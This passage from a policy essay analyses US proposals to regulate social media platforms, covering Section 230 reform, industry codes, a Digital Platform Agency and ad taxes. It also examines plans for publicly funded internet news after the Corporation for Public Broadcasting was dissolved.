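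Goodman returned to audits in her later work. She became senior adviser for algorithmic justice at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department. The agency's AI accountability report of March 2024 recommended independent evaluations of high-risk AI systems. Many other people were proposing AI audits by then, so the recommendation shows continuity in Goodman's thinking more than any influence of the 2019 plan on the government.

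### Narrowing Section 230 without repealing it

Shortly before the 2020 election, both Donald Trump and Joe Biden wanted to revoke Section 230 (Perault, *Section 230*, 2020). Kornbluh and Goodman opposed repeal. Most disinformation is lawful, so a person misled by a false story about vaccines would usually have nobody to sue, with or without Section 230. But repeal would make platforms liable for defamation and other unlawful posts, and since they cannot reliably identify these in advance, they would delete anything that looked risky.

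Bhagwat (2025), in *Social Media as the New Gatekeepers*, notes that people post "I'm going to kill you" thousands of times a day, nearly always as a joke or in anger. A few of these posts are real threats, and a platform liable for those few would have good reason to remove every such post. Public Knowledge, a group that favours regulating platforms, also credits Section 230 with discouraging excessive removal. Stanger (2024), by contrast, told a House committee that repealing Section 230 could bring gains for democracy and mental health.

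The roadmap contains four narrower options:

- **A safe harbour.** Only platforms that enforced the code of conduct would keep their immunity.
- **Reasonable steps.** A platform would lose immunity if it encouraged illegal content or failed to take reasonable steps against it, as the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes had proposed.
- **Advertisements.** Platforms would be liable for the ads they carry. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge wanted to cover all content that makes a platform money, but Kornbluh and Goodman thought this hard to define. An advertiser may target a Facebook post at chosen users, who then share it for nothing.
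- **Civil rights.** Immunity would not cover violations of civil rights law.

Three of these options expose platforms only to claims over conduct that is already unlawful, so by Kornbluh and Goodman's own reasoning they would do little about most disinformation. The safe harbour could reduce it indirectly, because a platform that ignored the code's rules on lawful falsehoods would lose its protection against defamation suits and every other claim that Section 230 now blocks. The threat is powerful, but a platform that lost its immunity would have an incentive to delete too much, which is the argument Kornbluh and Goodman make against repealing Section 230.

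Conditional liability protection may also be unconstitutional. Bhagwat thinks Congress could repeal Section 230 entirely, and could probably withdraw it for speech the First Amendment does not protect, as it did for posts promoting sex trafficking. But he argues that Congress could not withdraw immunity selectively for lawful speech. His example is a 2021 bill by Senator Amy Klobuchar that would have made platforms liable for health misinformation their algorithms promote. Tech Policy Press' *Regulated Democracy and Regulated Speech* likewise warns that using Section 230 to regulate lawful speech must meet the same First Amendment standards as direct regulation. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. Dawood (2025) notes that it decided *Moody v. NetChoice* on the requirements for challenging a whole statute, though it gave some guidance on what governments may do.

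Kornbluh seems to have moved to a more cautious position. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Kornbluh (2021) wanted to keep section 230(c)(2), which protects a platform's decisions to remove posts. Section 230(c)(1) stops people from suing a platform as the publisher of its users' posts, and courts had read it so broadly that it covered "neutral tools" that magnify unlawful content. She supported bills to remove this protection when a platform's design, such as opaque algorithmic promotion or paid ads, spread the worst illegal content, including stalking and international terrorism.

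She also brought back the safe harbour, three months after the fund had left Section 230 out of its sixteen fixes. She called lawsuits a "blunt instrument" because sometimes nobody has standing to sue over a harm to society, and companies need to know what the law expects. Her new framework would cover only "illegal and egregiously tortious activity", and courts could also consult it when deciding whether a company had been negligent. This version is much easier to defend than one that ties immunity to the roadmap's full code, but it would not cover most disinformation.

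### Practices or content?

Part of that code regulates practices. Platforms would accept limits on experimenting on users, similar to the ethical rules for research on people, and would give engagement less weight in their recommendations. Users could appeal to a tribunal, present evidence, cross-examine witnesses and receive reasons for the decision. This would be fair but hardly practical for every removal. Facebook took down 7 million posts for coronavirus misinformation between April and June 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Media*. If users had appealed 1 percent of those removals, the tribunal would have had 70,000 cases on this subject alone in three months.

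Other items are about content. Scientific and public health bodies such as the World Health Organization would guide the definition of "sound science", and civil rights groups would define hate groups. Search results would not favour vaccine misinformation, climate disinformation or white supremacists. Platforms would have to judge what a post says to apply the rules on vaccines or climate. They would also "white-list" independent news outlets that follow journalistic standards, promote them without charge and make them look different from Trojan horse outlets.

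Kornbluh and Goodman openly assign these subjects to the code because the First Amendment limits what the government can do about them, and they insist that government has "no role in determining content". That would be a sufficient answer if the platforms adopted the rules voluntarily, but the roadmap also makes the government a "backstop for compliance" and suggests tying immunity to the code. The state would then punish companies for breaking speech rules it could not have written itself. Kornbluh and Goodman could have avoided this by giving legal force only to the rules on disclosure, experiments and appeals, and leaving the rest to the platforms.

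Platforms deferred to experts during the pandemic. Facebook put a centre with information from health authorities at the top of users' feeds and added warnings to 98 million posts, and YouTube promoted sources it considered authoritative. The Congressional Research Service noted that some information people had believed to be accurate turned out to be wrong as the scientific consensus changed. Bhagwat calls it a "fiasco" that platforms at first labelled the theory that the virus escaped from a laboratory as misinformation, and says that some did the same to posts opposing mask mandates for children.

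Bhagwat opposes the general idea that platforms should take over the information-filtering role newspapers and broadcasters once had. He argues that the public trusted those gatekeepers largely because it had few alternatives, and that platforms, which profit by showing each user relevant content, have neither the incentive nor the expertise to replace them. He also objects to handing the decision to outside experts, because questions such as how long to close schools have no purely factual answer. This objection is convincing for policy disputes, but less so for claims like the one that vaccines cause autism, which Bhagwat himself treats as false. A code that deferred to experts only on settled facts would avoid much of his criticism, though someone would still have to decide which facts were settled.

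Other critics distrust the whole project. A libertarian writer in Reason (2022) warned of "a true dystopia" if a federal agency becomes the arbiter of truth. Weingarten (2025) told a Senate panel that efforts against disinformation are presented as technocratic but are "inherently political". Kornbluh had addressed this kind of objection when she launched the campaign. She criticized "false binaries" between doing nothing and letting the government decide what is true. She and Goodman also expected common rules to protect platforms from accusations of taking sides. The attacks on NewsGuard, which scores every site on the same published criteria, suggest that they were too optimistic.

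### A rival plan built on a duty of care

In August 2020, the month the Digital New Deal began, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, published a rival plan with Phil Verveer and Gene Kimmelman, the Shorenstein Center's *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions*. It proposes a Digital Platform Agency based on two old principles of common law. The duty of care requires a company to try to identify and reduce the harm its product may cause. In 1916 a New York court applied this duty to the carmaker Buick, even though another company had made the faulty wheel. The duty to deal requires the provider of an essential service to serve everyone impartially, as ferry operators once had to.

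A Code Council of industry and public representatives would draft rules for the agency to approve and enforce. If the results were inadequate, the agency could act alone. Wheeler and his co-authors compare this arrangement to the brokerage industry, where FINRA, a private body, regulates firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The government would have more control over the code than in the roadmap, where platforms and civil society negotiate it between themselves.

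The Digital Platform Agency would mainly protect consumers' privacy and competition between companies, so it would seldom need to consult the World Health Organization. A duty of care that covered lawful speech would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge, since courts have already ruled against state laws that required platforms to "mitigate" the harms of speech.

The NYU Stern group would have gone further in that direction. Its proposed industry standards, subject to government approval, could include limits on how often users encounter harmful content, measured, for instance, per 10,000 views. A regulator would have to decide what counts as harmful before enforcing such a limit.

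Wheeler and his colleagues also rejected placing the regulator within the FTC. They argued that an old agency brings decades of precedent and "muscle memory", and that the FTC was already responsible for matters from mergers to funeral homes and robocalls. Kornbluh and Goodman shared some of these doubts in 2019, but by December 2021 Kornbluh was asking for updated FTC rules.

### Washington's response

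Kornbluh's testimony is the clearest documented link between the plan and Congress. Legislators heard the proposals, but the bills she endorsed that day already existed. Goodman also had contact with other reformers. In *Regulating Social Media*, a report on Section 230, Barrett (2020) thanks her for her insights, but also thanks Brendan Carr, who later attacked NewsGuard, so the acknowledgement shows only that they talked. Six months later Barrett helped to write the NYU Stern recommendations, which combine an industry code, a regulator, exceptions to Section 230, wider disclosure of advertising and support for local news. One of the nine contributors, Clint Watts, was a fellow at a German Marshall Fund programme. The recommendations closely resemble the roadmap, most likely because a small circle of experts was exchanging ideas.

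Senator Michael Bennet's Digital Platform Commission Act looks more like the Wheeler plan. It included a Code Council, the term Wheeler and his colleagues had used, and nothing in the public record ties it to Kornbluh and Goodman. Bennet introduced the bill in 2022 and again, with Senator Peter Welch, in May 2023, but neither version became law. *The Blueprint for a New Government Agency* calls it the first bill in Congress to create an expert agency for the comprehensive regulation of digital platforms. Blaze Media's *Democratic Sens. Bennet and Welch seek to create new federal agency* presented it to conservative readers as a plan to "regulate speech and behavior online".

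Congress has spent more effort on Section 230, but according to a later report by the Congressional Research Service, some recent bills would push platforms to moderate more and others would discourage them from moderating. Shellenberger (2023), who accused the government of funding NewsGuard to drive advertisers away from disfavoured media, also wanted to narrow the law. He and Kornbluh could agree that the immunity was too broad and still disagree about what platforms should do.

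At a Senate hearing on Section 230's thirtieth anniversary, Senator Brian Schatz called it "preposterous" to treat the law as untouchable (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*). One witness, Matthew Bergman, represents families suing social media companies over harm to children. Inserra (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues for keeping strong protection in *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230*. Public Knowledge, which advocates regulation, gives product liability a prominent place in its *Policy Primer for Free Expression and Content Moderation* (2025), alongside privacy law, competition and algorithmic transparency. Product liability treats a harmful platform design somewhat like a defective product.

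By then, a federal body with any role in countering disinformation had become politically toxic. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board under Nina Jankowicz, a researcher whom the roadmap cites. According to Jankowicz (2025), critics called it a "Ministry of Truth" within hours, and the department abandoned it that year. In December 2024 Congress ended the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stay out of content moderation. Reason (2025) welcomed the order, arguing that the First Amendment protects misinformation.

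Senate Republicans held hearings that October on whether the Biden administration had forced platforms to remove posts. Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Transcript* that the Supreme Court had dismissed a lawsuit over this in 2024, by six votes to three, because the plaintiffs had shown no "concrete link" between official pressure and the platforms' restrictions. The Court did not decide how much pressure would be too much, a question that would have mattered a great deal to an agency with the power to enforce a code on vaccine misinformation.

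Kornbluh and Goodman had considered housing their regulator in the FTC and had suggested using NewsGuard's ratings to identify reliable news. In 2025, the FTC used its powers against NewsGuard. Kornbluh and Goodman's safeguards against regulatory capture dealt with lobbyists and slow rulemaking, but offered no comparable protection against political appointees who regard rating news outlets as censorship.

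## Public money and open systems for news and civic information

Kornbluh and Goodman also wanted public funding for news and civic information online, because rules that slow the spread of false stories do not fund accurate reporting. They called this proposal the "PBS of the Internet," after the American public television network. Their argument starts from the fact that news benefits people who don't pay for it. When a reporter exposes a corrupt mayor, the whole town benefits, including people who never bought the paper. The publisher cannot charge those people, so it will spend less on investigations than they are worth to the town. Economists call news a public good for this reason, and governments often fund public goods because markets produce too few of them. Advertising used to cover much of the cost of news, but a lot of that money now goes to the platforms.

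### The precedent of 1967

Jolly and Goodman (2021), in *A “Full Stack” Approach to Public Media in the United States*, trace American subsidies for news back to 1792, when Congress gave newspapers cheap postage. Their main model dates from 1967, when the Carnegie Commission on Educational Television proposed a noncommercial system to run alongside the commercial networks. Congress adopted many of its recommendations that year in the Public Broadcasting Act, which created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), a private nonprofit that passed federal money to local stations. The stations chose which national programmes to support, so politicians were two steps away from editorial decisions.

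Congress did not adopt the commission's plan to fund the CPB with a tax on television sets, so it had to rely on regular appropriations. Jolly and Goodman write that this often exposed the CPB to political interference. They mention an alternative proposed by other scholars, an independent trust fund, which a tax on platforms' advertising revenue could fill.

### Taxing advertisements

The roadmap calls this a "Superfund-type" tax, after the programme that taxed oil and chemical companies to help clean up toxic waste. The tax is meant to pay for news and to make a business built on data collection and viral content less profitable.

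The tax probably would not achieve its second aim. A platform that pays a 5 percent tax still keeps 95 cents of every extra dollar that an addictive feed earns, so it has almost the same reason to build one. It can also pass the tax on to advertisers. After Britain and Austria introduced digital taxes in 2020, Google added a 2 percent fee to advertisements shown in Britain and a 5 percent fee to those shown in Austria. If a local shop that advertises on a platform ends up paying part of the tax, as it might, the tax would still raise money for news but would hardly punish the platform.

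Maryland has provided the main American test of a digital advertising tax. According to the legal blog MSLaw, its 2021 law applies to companies with at least $100 million in global revenue and $1 million in digital advertising revenue from Maryland, and the rate rises from 2.5 to 10 percent with global revenue. The money is for schools, so the law doesn't test the news fund. The state had estimated the tax could raise about $250 million a year (AP's *Maryland Tax Court Voids Digital Ad Tax* (2026)). By July 2026 it had collected about $535.5 million and spent none of it because of lawsuits over the tax, Avalara (2026) reports.

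That averages just under $120 million a year since the tax took effect in 2022, less than half the estimate. But Maryland has a little under 2 percent of the US population, so by a crude calculation a national tax at the same rates could raise around $6 billion a year. The CPB used to provide roughly $600 million a year, according to Aspen Digital.

The legal results have been worse. A county court struck the tax down in 2022, but Maryland's highest court threw out that ruling in 2023 because the challengers had not first gone through the state's tax appeals process (VATupdate's *Maryland Supreme Court Vacates Decision Invalidating Gross Receipts Tax* (2023)). On 14 August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court ruled on the merits for the first time and ordered refunds for Apple, Google and Peacock. The court found that the tax violates the Internet Tax Freedom Act because Maryland has no comparable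 tax on offline advertising (Conduit Street's *Digital Ad Tax Ruling Adds to Blueprint Funding Pressure* (2026)). It also found that the tax violates the Constitution's protection of interstate commerce, because the rate is based on global revenue and so business outside Maryland can increase a company's bill there. Lawyers expect the state to appeal. Illinois, Utah and Washington, which had passed similar laws within the past year, are studying the ruling (TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (2026)).

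Neither objection should stop Congress, because both rules limit what states may do. The court also found a First Amendment violation, though, and platforms would probably raise a similar claim against a federal tax aimed only at them. According to PwC's *Maryland Tax Court finds digital advertising tax invalid*, the court suggested that a uniform sales tax on all advertising might have fared better under the Internet Tax Freedom Act and the interstate commerce rules. But that tax would also fall on newspapers and broadcasters, whose lost revenue Kornbluh and Goodman wanted to restore.

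Maryland also tried to stop companies from adding the tax to customers' bills as a separate charge. A federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that this ban violated the First Amendment.

### Who would receive the money

Kornbluh and Goodman suggest that an independent nonprofit like the CPB could distribute the money, or that citizens could receive vouchers for news organisations of their choice. Besides local reporting, the money could pay for fact-checking, media literacy and voter information, and for making government data and publicly funded research easier to find. The fund might support only outlets that follow journalistic codes, for example by publishing corrections and separating news from opinion. To identify them, it might rely on NewsGuard or the Trust Project, which promotes transparency standards for news sites.

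Vouchers would give the nonprofit less power to favour particular outlets, but someone would still have to decide which outlets could accept them. An outlet judged ineligible would lose income as well as prestige, so the disputes would probably be even fiercer than those over NewsGuard's ratings. Since the FTC has used its powers against NewsGuard, a federal programme seems unlikely to rely on the company's scores any time soon.

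Public money can also shape coverage without anyone censoring a story. *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts* (Folkenflik, 2026), an NPR report on public media's first year without federal support, gives the example of South Dakota Public Broadcasting. To keep its state funding, the network had promised to continue broadcasting the whole legislative session and every varsity high-school game. When it lost its federal money, it cut its newsroom instead, laying off seven of its 11 journalists.

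New Jersey tried to limit politicians' influence by having five of its public universities run the Civic Information Consortium, a charity established in 2018 that makes grants for reporting, community dialogue and civic technology. Each project pairs a university with local groups, news outlets or technologists.

The roadmap says New Jersey had recently provided $2 million, but the July 2018 article it cites has $5 million in its headline. The $5 million figure dates from the summer when the state was setting up the fund, and the $2 million figure from early 2020. Neither shows how much the consortium has paid out in grants. Even $5 million would have been only about 55 cents per resident, while the CPB's money came to roughly $1.75 per American each year. Most of the consortium's funding came from a one-time source, the sale of the state's public television licences.

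### The full stack

Paying reporters does not guarantee them an audience. Goodman warned in *Building Civic Infrastructure for the 21st Century*, her November 2020 German Marshall Fund essay for #Tech2021, that good journalism could still lose "the battle for attention". Public television once had a similar problem because many sets could not receive the UHF frequencies its stations used. Congress solved it in the 1960s by requiring manufacturers to build sets that could. Goodman wanted comparable measures for the internet, and in 2021 she and Sanjay Jolly, then a doctoral candidate in communication, developed them for each layer of the "stack", an engineering term for technologies built on one another.

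| Layer | Broadcast era | Proposal for the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Community institutions | Universities that housed early public radio | Libraries, universities and community centres that produce and share local information |
| Physical network | Reserved frequencies and local transmitters | Broadband for everyone |
| Protocols and distribution | Television sets able to receive public channels | Open technical standards, a public platform and a choice of filters |
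| Content | Grants mainly to radio and television stations | Grants to many kinds of producer, in any medium |
| Data and governance, across all layers | The CPB and station advisory boards | A Corporation for Public Media, privacy rules and searchable archives |

Jolly and Goodman put libraries and universities at the bottom of the stack because people already trust them. Libraries could teach media literacy or host citizens' assemblies, and universities could run much of the system's research. They cite a media centre in an old post office in Urbana, Illinois, which houses a nonprofit newspaper, a low-power radio station, a library and public computers. Such places are valuable but reach only people who visit. Jolly and Goodman acknowledge that the institutions would need help to expand this work and connect it to a digital network.

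Congress has done the most for the physical layer. The infrastructure law of November 2021 set aside about $65 billion for broadband, for reasons that went far beyond news. *Imagining a New Public Sphere* (Goodman, Slater and Hand, 2022) adds another possibility, a new television standard that lets stations broadcast data files as well as programmes. These broadcasts can reach homes without internet access, and they cost the same whether 100 people receive them or 1,000.

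The paper proposes opening federal content grants to independent journalists, nonprofits, schools and local governments. Steve Waldman, then president of the journalism programme Report for America, agreed that too much CPB money went to television (Axios' *The push for a "PBS for the internet"*). Including local governments is odd because scrutinising them is one of the main reasons to subsidise local news. A city could use a grant to publish flattering stories about its mayor, though it could also use one for something useful, such as streaming council meetings.

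The data rules would treat public media organisations as "information fiduciaries", which owe users duties of loyalty and care much as a lawyer does to a client. The organisations would have to disclose what data they collect, who receives it and how long they keep it, and they could never collect certain sensitive data, such as some biometrics.

The paper's closing recommendations are less complete than the layers suggest. They would turn the CPB into a Corporation for Public Media with a "substantially revised mandate and funding structure" but give no budget. They omit the advertising tax, which the text treats only as one possible source of money. They also do not specify who would write the technical standards or enforce the mandates.

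### Choosing who ranks the feed

The most ambitious part of the paper concerns distribution and builds on two ideas from the roadmap. Portability lets users take their data, such as their contacts, to another service. Interoperability also lets them keep exchanging messages with friends who stay on the old one. Kornbluh and Goodman point to Instagram, which grew quickly partly because new users could import their friends from Twitter and Facebook. Twitter cut off that access in 2012. A legal duty to share data on fair terms would prevent a platform from cutting off a competitor's access once that competitor became a threat.

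The same openness would let users choose who ranks their feeds. A platform would make its posts available through a standard interface, and another organisation's software, called "middleware", would sort them before the user saw them. One filter might promote local publishers, another might hide abuse, and a third might use NewsGuard's ratings. Anyone who distrusted NewsGuard could pick a different filter without losing contact with friends. This is a better way to judge news than a single list of approved outlets, because no one rating would bind everybody.

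Axios objected that letting people tune their own feeds "could exacerbate filter bubbles", in which they see only what they already agree with. Goodman and Jolly answered that trusted local institutions would improve the overall mix of information people see by producing and promoting material such as public health updates and local election news. That might help people who are indifferent to local news, but a committed partisan could choose a filter that removes it. Meta's 2020 experiment, in which people with a chronological feed saw more untrustworthy content, is also a reason for caution. However, platforms already personalise feeds to hold attention, so people see different material even without middleware.

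Many users would never choose a filter. Jolly and Goodman would give them default filters that favour civic information and explain how they work. Whoever set those defaults would have considerable influence over what people read, and on a publicly funded platform that could revive the fear of government control.

Middleware also requires the big platforms to cooperate. The recommendations would mandate interoperability and portability "in the public media stack", which would not by itself require Facebook to open its feed. Elsewhere in the paper, Jolly and Goodman praise Senator Mark Warner's ACCESS Act of 2019, which would have imposed such requirements on large platforms, but the bill did not pass. Goodman and colleagues returned to the problem in 2022, arguing that people would be more willing to join a public-service network if they could still reach friends on other services. They cited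 PubHubs, a Dutch project that builds communication tools for community institutions on Matrix, an open messaging standard.

Open protocols have since spread, mostly outside the biggest services, but most people still use feeds that only the platform can rank. Bluesky, whose users can choose among feeds built by other people, passed 40 million registered accounts in late 2025. Meta's Threads can exchange some posts with Mastodon, a network of independently run servers. Utah passed a law in 2025 requiring social media companies to support portability and interoperability. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires WhatsApp to work with rival messaging apps but does not require social networks to work with each other.

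### After the CPB

In the summer of 2025, Congress took back $1.1 billion it had allocated for public broadcasting (Nieman Reports' *With Cuts to Federal Funding*). The board of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) voted unanimously on 10 December to dissolve the organisation and announced the decision on 5 January 2026 (the Washington Examiner's *Board vote dissolves defunded Corporation for Public Broadcasting*, 2026). The board could have kept the CPB as an unfunded shell but worried about "political misuse or legal risk" (Radio Ink's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting Officially Votes to Disband*).

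The institution that Jolly and Goodman wanted to rebuild therefore no longer exists. Its end supports their warning about appropriations, since even money that Congress had already approved was not safe. Congress would have found it harder to take money from a trust fund that it had fully endowed at the start. A fund that depended on a continuing advertising tax would have been almost as vulnerable as appropriations, because Congress could repeal the tax.

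The courts offer only partial protection. NPR and several stations sued over President Trump's earlier executive order against funding public media and won in March 2026. The ruling lets federal agencies fund stations if Congress authorises the money, but it does not require Congress to provide any.

Local stations have so far done better than many people feared. At the Aspen Digital meeting, Tim Isgitt of Public Media Company estimated that about half of public media organisations were in distress and that 43 million Americans could lose local service within a year without help. Foundations had by then committed more than $60 million to an emergency fund. Folkenflik reports that by July 2026 stations had laid off more than 500 people, but NPR had lost only two member stations. Donors gave South Dakota's network a record $8 million. WNIN in Indiana lost nearly half its budget, including its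 state funding, but still expected a surplus after members gave about 40 percent more than usual.

Conservatives can reasonably cite these results as evidence that listeners will pay for public media themselves. But one year of donations driven by anger is a short test, and the head of KCRW in Los Angeles said donations were already falling back towards normal. Donations also depend on wealth, and Waldman, who now runs Rebuild Local News, told the Aspen meeting that relying on donors pulls stations towards educated, high-income audiences. Residents of the 210 American counties with no local news source may be the least able to replace federal money.

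Since the CPB closed, Deluca (2026) has drawn on the 2021 paper in *Rethinking Public Media, Together*, part of a Harvard research project on designing a new public media system from scratch. For now, the states are doing more than the federal government to support journalism. Illinois and New York give employers refundable tax credits for hiring reporters, and other states have tried direct grants through independent nonprofits or considered vouchers. Tax credits don't require a body to choose which stories or outlets to fund, but the state still has to define who counts as a reporter.
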